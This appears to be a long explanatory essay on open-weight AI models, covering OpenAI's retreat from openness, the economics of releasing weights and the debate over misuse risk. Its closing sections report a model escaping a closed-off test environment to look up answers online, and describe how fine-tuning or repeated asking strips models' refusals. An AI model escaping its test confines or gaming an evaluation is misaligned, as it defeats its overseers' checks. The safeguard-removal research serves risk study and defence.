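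OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2's full weights because of safety concerns, but published them in November, after Microsoft had invested, when it could have tried to sell access instead. This suggests that the concerns were not a cover for commercial plans, even though OpenAI created a for-profit company a month after announcing the model. It did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025.

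### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said it did this because it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and because no existing legal structure let it raise such sums while serving its mission.

Investors and employees could own stakes in OpenAI LP, but the non-profit's board controlled it. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor had to accept that OpenAI LP's duty to the Charter came first, even if this cost them part or all of their stake.

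OpenAI also capped each investor's total return, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times the money they put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds.

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which has a cap of $1 billion. The investor keeps everything if the stake earns $400 million, but if it earns $1.5 billion, the non-profit gets the $500 million above the cap. A later investor who put in the same amount with a cap of, say, 20 times the investment would keep only $200 million of that $1.5 billion, leaving $1.3 billion for the non-profit.

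The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Until then, a first-round investor gained from every extra dollar and had as much reason to want revenue as an investor in any other company. The cap also limited only how much investors could earn, so OpenAI could still make money by keeping its models secret. The Charter, which had priority over profit, already said OpenAI expected to publish less.

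OpenAI was also closer to selling its technology than the announcement suggested. In the announcement, OpenAI hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. In the draft Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI was also open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim". Altman also told Musk that he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

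In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become the preferred partner for commercialising whatever OpenAI developed short of AGI. Brockman saw no conflict between this arrangement and OpenAI's founding ideas, because OpenAI could choose what to license and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. In October Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019).

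The emails from 2017 support the claim that cost was the real reason for the new structure. But once investors expected a return, each new model was also something OpenAI could sell.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a May 2020 paper. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper gave its design, size and mix of training data, so a well-funded team could try to build something similar, but OpenAI did not release the weights. In June it began offering access through an online service. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself, while everyone else could use GPT-3 only through the service.

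OpenAI gave several reasons for offering GPT-3 as a service. Sales would help to pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. The safety argument was reasonable. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and GPT-3 was a clear improvement. But OpenAI's own monitoring had found hardly any misuse of GPT-2, and it didn't plan to release GPT-3's weights gradually, as it had with GPT-2. The licence to Microsoft is harder to explain by safety, because caution may be a reason to let very few companies have a model, but not a reason to choose OpenAI's largest investor as the only one.

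When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the science too. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how it had assembled the data and trained the model, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It planned to share more details with some third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

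In its Charter, OpenAI had predicted that it would publish less because of safety and security. It now added competition as a reason and listed it first. On its early website, OpenAI had ruled out keeping information private for private benefit, and withholding information to protect a product from competitors looks very much like that.

OpenAI could answer that its lead serves everyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far ahead can take more precautions, and if GPT-4's design were public, other companies would catch up sooner. This argument is serious, and close to the one Sutskever made in 2016, but it would justify almost any secrecy that helps the business, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI uses its lead to be more careful. Because OpenAI cited competition and safety in the same sentence, outsiders also can't tell whether safety alone would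 have led it to withhold as much.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024. His complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), argued that OpenAI had abandoned its original mission of creating open-source technology free of undue corporate influence and had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

OpenAI replied by publishing emails, including Sutskever's "less open" message and Musk's reply, "Yup". It argued that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and that Musk knew this "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". This is a strong defence against Musk personally. He had also approved the answer to Wired and the draft of the Charter. When Altman sent him the announcement of the capped-profit company, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

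The broader argument also has merit, because most people lack the computers and skills to run a large model and so have no use for its weights. OpenAI pointed out that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its service. It also cited an organisation in Kenya and India that had used its models to offer farmers cheap advice; those farmers would have gained little from a paper describing GPT-4's design.

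But the founders also wanted to spread power over AI. In the launch statement they said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and evenly distributed. Someone who uses a free service depends on the company's prices and rules, and can't inspect or change the model. The emails also prove only what Musk knew, not what OpenAI owed to other donors or to researchers who had joined because of its public statements.

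Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the non-profit as much as $150 billion. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk also sought to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. None of these remedies alone would have made a model public.

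On 18 May a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No ruling on the appeal appears to have followed by December 2026.

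### What the non-profit protected

The non-profit's board legally controlled OpenAI from its launch through GPT-4. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, and publishing was only one way to pursue this. If the board believed secrecy would benefit humanity more, it was free to choose secrecy and could even argue that it had a duty to. If the founding documents had required OpenAI to publish every model's weights within, say, a year, outsiders could at least have seen when it broke the rule.

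Investors later weakened OpenAI's structure. In late 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company without caps on profit, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University. OpenAI completed its conversion in 2025, after long negotiations with two state attorneys general. Its tax filing for 2024, which it released in November 2025, shortened the mission statement and dropped the word "safely" (Fortune, 2026).

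The non-profit still has some power. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the conversion, found the final terms substantially better than OpenAI's first proposal. The campaign's later update, Not For Private Gain (2026), describes a non-profit safety committee that is supposed to be able to halt a model's release. OpenAI is under no comparable obligation to release its models.

A strict duty to publish might have kept OpenAI open, but it would probably also have kept it small. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Donors had given OpenAI roughly $135 million in total. Most investors who put in billions want something to sell, so a laboratory that intends to publish its strongest models needs a funder who benefits from their publication.

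## Why companies gave their models away, 2020–2024

OpenAI found no donors willing to spend billions on models that it would then give away. Other groups did publish large models in the same years. EleutherAI and BLOOM relied on donated or public computing, Stability AI and Mistral on venture capital, and Meta on its advertising revenue. How long each could keep publishing depended largely on what its funder gained from the releases.

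A model is expensive to train and almost free to copy, but every answer it produces takes chips and electricity. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* separates the fixed cost of research and training from the cost of running the model. Publishing the weights spares everyone else only the fixed cost. A closed developer charges more than the running cost and uses the difference to help cover training. Once the weights are public, any hosting provider (a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access) can offer the same product without having to recover training costs. Providers undercut one another until the price is close to the running cost, and the developer has to match it.

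### Selling the model or selling something else

Suppose two companies, Larch and Tern, each spend $100 million a year on training, and running either company's model costs $1 per unit of use. These numbers are invented.

Larch sells access to its model and nothing else. If it keeps the weights private, customers buy 100 million units at $3 each, which leaves $200 million after running costs. If it publishes them, hosting providers sell the same model at $1.10 a unit. Demand doubles to 200 million units, but Larch keeps only a quarter of the market and earns 10 cents on each unit, for a total of $5 million.

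Tern runs a social network and earns its money from advertising. It has few business customers, so selling access to a closed model would bring in only $40 million after running costs. But Tern uses 500 million units a year in its own apps. If it publishes the weights, outside programmers find ways to run the model 10 percent more cheaply, which saves Tern $50 million. Cheap AI also helps people make more videos and adverts for the network, which is worth another $80 million. The network is a complement of the model, meaning it gains value when the model gets cheaper.

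| $ million a year | Larch, closed | Larch, open | Tern, closed | Tern, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access sales, after running costs | 200 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Savings on its own use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Extra advertising profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Preparing the release | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Training | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Total | 100 | −105 | −60 | 20 |

Publishing its model leaves Larch $205 million worse off and Tern $80 million better off. Tern would be better off not publishing if it could earn more than $120 million from selling access, or if rival networks used the free model to take more than $80 million of its advertising profit.

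The example is a little unfair to Larch, because a host with unusually low costs can make money even when everyone sells the same thing. In Stratechery's illustration, three suppliers can each produce 10 units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The price has to cover the costs of the most expensive supplier that buyers still need, so it settles at $20. The first supplier then earns $10 a unit, the second $5 and the third nothing. A developer that runs its own model more efficiently than anyone else could be in the first supplier's position. But it would have to beat companies that specialise in running other people's models, and having paid to train the model would give it no advantage over them.

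A developer can also write a licence that stops hosts from selling access to the model without paying. The weights then work as a free sample. Stability and Mistral both eventually did this with some of their models.

### Donated chips and a public supercomputer

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could read the discussions and join in.

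In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, under a permissive licence. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that keeping weights private does too little to prevent misuse and mainly stops outside researchers from studying large models. They trained the model on 96 chips provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave had a commercial interest in the release because it rents out computing power, which is a complement of any model that people can run for themselves. According to EleutherAI's own history, CoreWeave and a partner were already running the model on a new commercial service a week before the weights came out.

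EleutherAI had more trouble keeping people than getting chips. Volunteers wouldn't do boring work, and those who learned to train large models could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year elsewhere. After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, several leading members left for OpenAI, Stability or a start-up Leahy had founded. The model had been the largest freely available language model, but by the end of 2022 it was tied with two others for sixth. The group decided that others were now publishing large models in its place, and turned to studying how models work. In 2023 it became a non-profit with funding from Stability, CoreWeave, the design company Canva and others, The Decoder reported. Its director, Stella Biderman, later asked US senators for more funding for open research.

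BLOOM, released in the summer of 2022, had 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, the collaboration that built it. The French state gave BigScience computing time on its Jean Zay supercomputer, a grant BigScience valued at about €3 million. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). BLOOM's licence lets anyone use the model but bans a list of harmful uses, so it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

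Nobody needed BLOOM to make money, so it faced none of the commercial pressure that Larch does. But the grant paid for one model, and BigScience did not train a larger successor. By 2024, Meta was using almost thirty times as many chip hours on a single model as BLOOM had taken. Public money can keep development open for as long as a government keeps paying, but the amount needed has grown a great deal since 2022.

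### Stability AI runs out of money

Stability AI, founded by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Mostaque estimated that training it would have cost about $600,000 at market prices. In October the company announced that it had raised $101 million at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by Coatue and Lightspeed. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued the company at a tenth of that and it was behind on its Amazon cloud bills. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that for a long time the company was "just giving these models away for free" and looking for revenue elsewhere.

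Stability AI projected only $11 million in revenue for 2023, against $153 million in costs, according to *Instability at Stability AI*. Data Center Dynamics, citing Forbes, reports that computing alone was on track to cost $99 million, and that in October the company was planning not to pay a $7 million Amazon bill for August. The projected revenue would have covered about a ninth of the computing costs.

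Stability also considered renting out its computing power. According to internal documents described by The Deep Dive, the company projected that this could bring in $139 million in 2024, or 98 percent of expected revenue. That would have left roughly $3 million for everything else it sold, including access to its own models. The projection suggests that Stability thought its computing power was worth more to customers than its models.

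Coatue demanded Mostaque's resignation in October 2023, and he stepped down in March 2024. Openness was only part of Stability's trouble. Former employees said the business had no structure, and Mathews and Garfinkle report that prospective investors never received the financial documents they were waiting for. Closed rivals such as Midjourney were also improving quickly. Better management would have reduced Stability's spending, but the company would still have needed something to sell that others couldn't offer at cost.

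In June 2024 a group of investors that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, rescued Stability AI with new money and installed a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, as Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported. By December the company had no debt and made its money from licences and paid access, according to Fortune (2024). Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Stability's revenue at $8 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2024. Businesses can still use Stable Diffusion 3.5 for free, but only if they earn less than $1 million a year.

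In August 2026 Stability announced another $76 million in funding, bringing the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million. The investors include Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies (Stability AI, 2026). At the same time it released the weights of Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models trained entirely on licensed recordings, according to Futurum's *Stability AI's $76M Bet*. Stability still publishes models, but on a smaller scale and with backers who own music and games.

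### Mistral keeps its best model

Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 and raised €105 million two months later, before they had a product. In September they released Mistral 7B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model was small but good for its size, and it made the company famous among programmers. In December Mistral released a stronger model, Mixtral, on the same terms and raised another €385 million.

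In February 2024 Mistral kept its best model, Mistral Large, for paying customers. Microsoft offered the model on its cloud and invested €15 million. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that Mistral Large had cost less than €20 million to train and that sales had to pay for research. This is Larch's reasoning, and it is hard to fault. The free models had already brought Mistral attention, recruits and investors. Giving away another model would have brought less of each, while the cost of the next model kept rising.

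Mistral closed only some of its models. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research only and required a paid licence for commercial use. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That December it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 again. A week later it released Devstral 2 under a licence that excludes large companies. So Mistral entered 2026 offering fully permissive, restricted and closed models. It chooses a licence for each model, so customers can't assume the next release will have the same terms.

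### Llama, from the leak to the largest open model

Meta announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers, who could not use them commercially. Within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept spreading.

The leak probably did Meta more good than harm. Programmers soon had the smaller models running on laptops, and a team at Stanford University fine-tuned one to follow instructions for less than $600. In an internal memo that leaked that May, a Google engineer called Meta the clear winner because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Meta could use most of the improvements itself, like the 10 percent saving in Tern's case.

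In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, but the licence required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. This affected only a handful of the largest technology companies, including Meta's direct rivals. Zuckerberg later said that Meta also had deals with some of the big cloud companies that resold Llama, because it thought it should get part of the revenue.

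Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models of the time. It was also far more expensive to train than earlier open models:

| Model | Released | Reported training effort | Who paid | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 96 chips | CoreWeave | Any use |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 1.08 million chip hours | French state | Free, with banned uses |
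| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | 150,000 chip hours | Stability AI | Free, with banned uses |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 1.02 million chip hours | Meta | Approved researchers only |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | less than €20 million | Mistral AI | Not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.8 million hours on faster chips | Meta | Free, except for the largest companies |

If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, the last training run would have cost about $62 million. Stability could not have afforded that, but Meta made a profit of $62 billion in 2024, about a thousand times as much.

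### Zuckerberg's argument and its conditions

Mark Zuckerberg explained the release the same day in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of it is about benefits to others. He wrote that developers could adapt Llama to their own data without sending that data to another company, and could run the 405-billion-weight model for about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also argued that wide access makes the world safer. His account of why openness was good for Meta is the part that matters for whether the company would keep publishing its models.

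Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must never depend on a competitor's closed technology. He complained about the fees and rules that Apple, which controls the iPhone, imposes on Meta's apps. To avoid the same dependence in AI, Meta needed its own model. It also needed other companies to build tools and chips around that model, which they would do only if they could use it freely.

This reason for publishing Llama depends on other developers adopting it. If they settle on another company's open model, Meta gets little outside help from publishing Llama. Meta could even use that other model and still avoid Apple-style restrictions, if the licence allowed it.

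Zuckerberg also expected that competition would remain close and that publishing any one model would therefore not give away a large advantage. That was true of Llama 3.1, which had several rivals of similar quality. But in the same letter he predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year. If Meta had pulled well ahead, publishing would have given away much more, so the argument for openness works best for a company that is slightly behind.

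The third condition, that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to its models, is the most fragile because Meta can change its business model. "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model," Mark Zuckerberg wrote, so publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. The more Meta could earn from selling AI, the more revenue each open release would cost it, as with Tern's $120 million threshold. Kitson reported that by late 2026 Meta was still publishing some models but keeping a stronger one, Muse Wonder, closed.

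Finally, he pointed to Meta's record. It had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them, and it had benefited from outsiders' work on its programming tools. This is good evidence that Meta can gain from openness. A 10 percent saving should also be worth more as Meta spends more on computing. But Meta can get these savings by opening an older or smaller model while keeping its best one private.

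These releases did not commit companies to releasing future models. Zuckerberg had said in an interview that April that he was not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would withhold a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. The computer scientist and investor Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, calls such releases "a courtesy, not a commitment". He wants governments and philanthropists to fund open AI instead, through grants of computing time like the one behind BLOOM.

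### Do free weights discourage investment?

A company like Tern can afford to publish its model, but the free model also competes with Larch's paid one. On 17 July 2026, a day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they slow AI down by deterring spending on AI infrastructure. onusoz (2026) reposted the full text. Ball helped to draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now leads strategic futures at OpenAI, which loses business to open models.

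Ball had explained the mechanism more clearly a month earlier, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*. A laboratory recovers much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If an open model of similar quality arrives sooner, this profitable period is shorter. Investors who expect this will put less into the next model, and the frontier will advance more slowly. Ball thinks one probable result is that the state pays for AI as a public service, which he calls "full AI communism". He says that while in government he was lobbied to support a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

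Ball limits the claim to the frontier. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that he accepts that open models spread existing abilities about as fast as closed ones do. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that applying AI to real problems is progress too. The two disagree about what counts as progress, and Ball could accept Chilson's objection without giving up his own point about investment.

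Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that favours free markets, argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that when a product becomes a commodity, investment moves elsewhere. Companies built Android and most of the cloud industry on Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, and made their money from services and applications. Private companies also paid for much of Linux itself, so free software doesn't have to end up being provided by the state.

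Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself by saying both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will end investment in it. In Stout's view, free models are no threat if customers will pay for the best ones, and if customers switch, they have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra price.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because customers who switch to a free model are choosing between existing products, which shows little about whether the next one is worth creating. Readers would also switch to free copies of a novel the week it came out, even if the novel was worth writing. Patents and copyright exist because people will take free copies of work that was worth creating. The comparison with Linux supports Stout better, but it has the same limit as the comparison with Elasticsearch, because a new model needs a whole new training run.

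Stout has a better answer to the related charge that Chinese companies are dumping, or selling below cost to ruin competitors. A company that dumps needs to raise prices later to recover its losses, and it is hard to see how it could do that with weights that anyone can already download.

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, agrees with Ball that open models cut the laboratories' profits and will make it harder for them to raise money, but he rejects Ball's conclusion. He doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies, and he welcomes slower progress at the frontier because it gives society more time to adapt. Stratechery doubts that progress will slow. It expects the leading laboratories to have the lowest costs for work of a given quality, and to earn more from growing use than they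 lose through lower prices.

### The evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would compare a closed model's profit margin before and after an open model matches it. Prices alone are misleading. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million word fragments read and $15 per million written, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 is 44 percent cheaper per fragment for a job with nine fragments read for every one written. But Stratechery notes that K3 reportedly needs many more fragments to do the same work, and the saving disappears if it needs about 1.8 times as many. A chip shortage also kept all providers' prices above running costs.

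Closed laboratories also compete with one another, so a falling margin might have nothing to do with open weights. A fair test would compare margins on tasks that an open model can do with margins on tasks that only closed models can do. If both fell equally, that would count against Ball's explanation. Only the laboratories have the figures needed to run this test.

*Kimi*, an analysis by the venture investor Wing, reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of traffic but received less than 4 percent of spending at Vercel, which gives developers access to many different models. Customers there paid about ten times as much per token for closed models. So buyers were still spending heavily on closed models in mid-2026, as Stout would expect, but the open models' share of traffic had nearly tripled in two months. If their share of spending follows, companies will find it harder to raise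 money for the next closed model.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all spent more on infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model close to the frontier that January. This counts against any strong version of Ball's claim, but not against a weaker version in which they would have spent even more without open competition. Better evidence for the claim would be a laboratory raising less than it sought, or cancelling a training run, because investors pointed to a free rival.

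Ball's prediction about the state is easier to check, because it depends on who pays for the open models that stay near the frontier. He is wrong about where open weights lead if companies such as Meta keep funding these models to support their other products. If only governments and state-supported companies still fund them, he is right about the state's role, whether or not "communism" is the right word for it.

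## The dispute over the danger of releasing weights, 2023–2026

Some developers withhold their models because they fear misuse. OpenAI gave this reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, though the model turned out to be of little use to criminals. By 2023 language models had improved so much that the worry returned in a more serious form. That September, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some upcoming models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They suggested that developers could get many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as giving vetted researchers access or releasing a model in stages.

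The case against publishing the strongest models has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. People can remove a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that are supposed to make it refuse harmful requests.
3. Without safeguards, the model gives people a real additional ability to do serious harm.
4. Defenders gain less from the release than attackers do.

Together, these four claims imply that publishing the model makes the world less safe. Someone who accepts them could still favour publication if its other benefits, such as competition, privacy and research, were large enough, but that position is hard to hold about a model that would help people start a pandemic.

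### Marginal risk

Few people deny that somebody could misuse an open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much harm a release adds to what existing technology already allows, which they call the marginal risk. Releasing a model that explains how to pick a lock adds hardly any risk, because plenty of videos already explain it.

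Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Suppose the fear is that a person with no laboratory training will use a new open model to make a known virus. An analyst would:

1. specify the threat, including who the attacker is and what the model is supposed to help with;
2. estimate the risk without open models, when the attacker has only search engines, textbooks and closed models;
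3. check which defences already exist, such as DNA suppliers that screen their orders;
4. give evidence of how much the open model adds;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too thin to establish the marginal risk. Earlier studies had also covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions, which explains some of the disagreement. For instance, researchers might show that a model answers dangerous questions but not check whether a search engine answers them equally well.

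An open model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people try to build a weapon, 10 would succeed with a search engine, 14 with a closed model they trick into helping, and 15 with a new open model. The open model adds five successes compared with the search engine but only one compared with the closed model. If the closed model's provider then stops the trickery, the open model's marginal risk rises from one to five, although the open model hasn't changed.

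Marginal risk can also mislead across successive releases. If each new open model raises attackers' success rate by 10 percent over the previous one, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the rate is 2.6 times as high. Analysts can avoid this by comparing every release with the same baseline. Developers who want to publish have a reason to compare their model with the latest competing model instead, because the added risk then looks smaller.

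### Nobody can recall published weights

Supporters of open models accept this premise. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies conceded in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

This matters most when someone discovers a problem after the release. Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 came under scrutiny in August for escaping a closed-off test environment to look up the answers online. The developer of a closed model could have corrected such behaviour for every user at once, but Moonshot could only publish a better model and hope people switched to it.

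Many users want this permanence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models give people a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A published model may also become less dangerous with time. As programmers fix the flaws it can find, a model from 2026 will be less useful for attacking the software of 2030. But a lot of old software stays in use for years without being fixed, and the human immune system can't be updated the way software can.

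### Removing safeguards

OpenAI confirmed on one of its own models, gpt-oss, that safeguards are easy to remove. It released the model's weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the larger version extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of these requests, and the training could leave its general abilities intact.

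Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer. One skilled person can also remove a model's refusals and share the result for others to use. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

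With some recent models, testers didn't need to remove any safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but complied after being asked again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI adds that people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

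In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Nathan Lambert says he thinks critics exaggerate how much more dangerous open models are than closed ones. He points out that people keep tricking closed services into doing forbidden things, and that members of a Discord group got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos while the company was still limiting it to a few testers. He thinks such breaches put dangerous abilities in the wrong hands much faster than open weights do, because fine-tuning a model with more than a trillion weights is difficult.

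A model's size gives some protection against misuse. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, so an attacker would need about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Few people own that many, but renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40 an hour. Training the model further takes more chips and more skill. So K3 is probably out of reach for a lone amateur trying to modify it in private, but not for a criminal group with money. Smaller models are also getting better. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with the closed models it used for comparison and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

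Lambert is right that closed services leak, and each leak reduces the marginal risk of publishing a comparable model. But a company can lock out intruders it discovers and block tricks it learns about. Lambert accepts that closed services should in principle be able to offer better security, though he says nobody has yet demonstrated this.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising answer is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, so that removing its refusals reveals little. O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion word fragments. They filtered out material related to biological weapons.

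A simple program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and stayed in. In the strictest version, the researchers removed the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

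The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and just as well on other subjects. They also resisted attacks in which the researchers trained them on up to 300 million word fragments of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. This resistance was more than ten times greater than that of the best safeguards developers add after training.

This is an impressive result, but the attack was small compared with the one OpenAI had imagined for gpt-oss. A single modern chip could probably process 300 million word fragments in about a day, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with more than a million dollars for computing. The models were also weak. When O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one, it could answer half the questions on a four-option test of hazardous biology, where guessing gets a quarter right.

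They also found a more basic weakness. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question or the model could search for it. An older method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the missing information.

Partial filtering seems to achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way, but they found no clear difference. The remaining data presumably still covered most of what had been removed.

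Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim: not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting software flaws:

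| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3, and filtering removed less than 10 points of that gain. Filtering did lower K3.1 Pro's score below that of an open model already available for download, so Moonshot could say that on this test its marginal risk was close to zero. But most of the gain in hacking ability evidently came from skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

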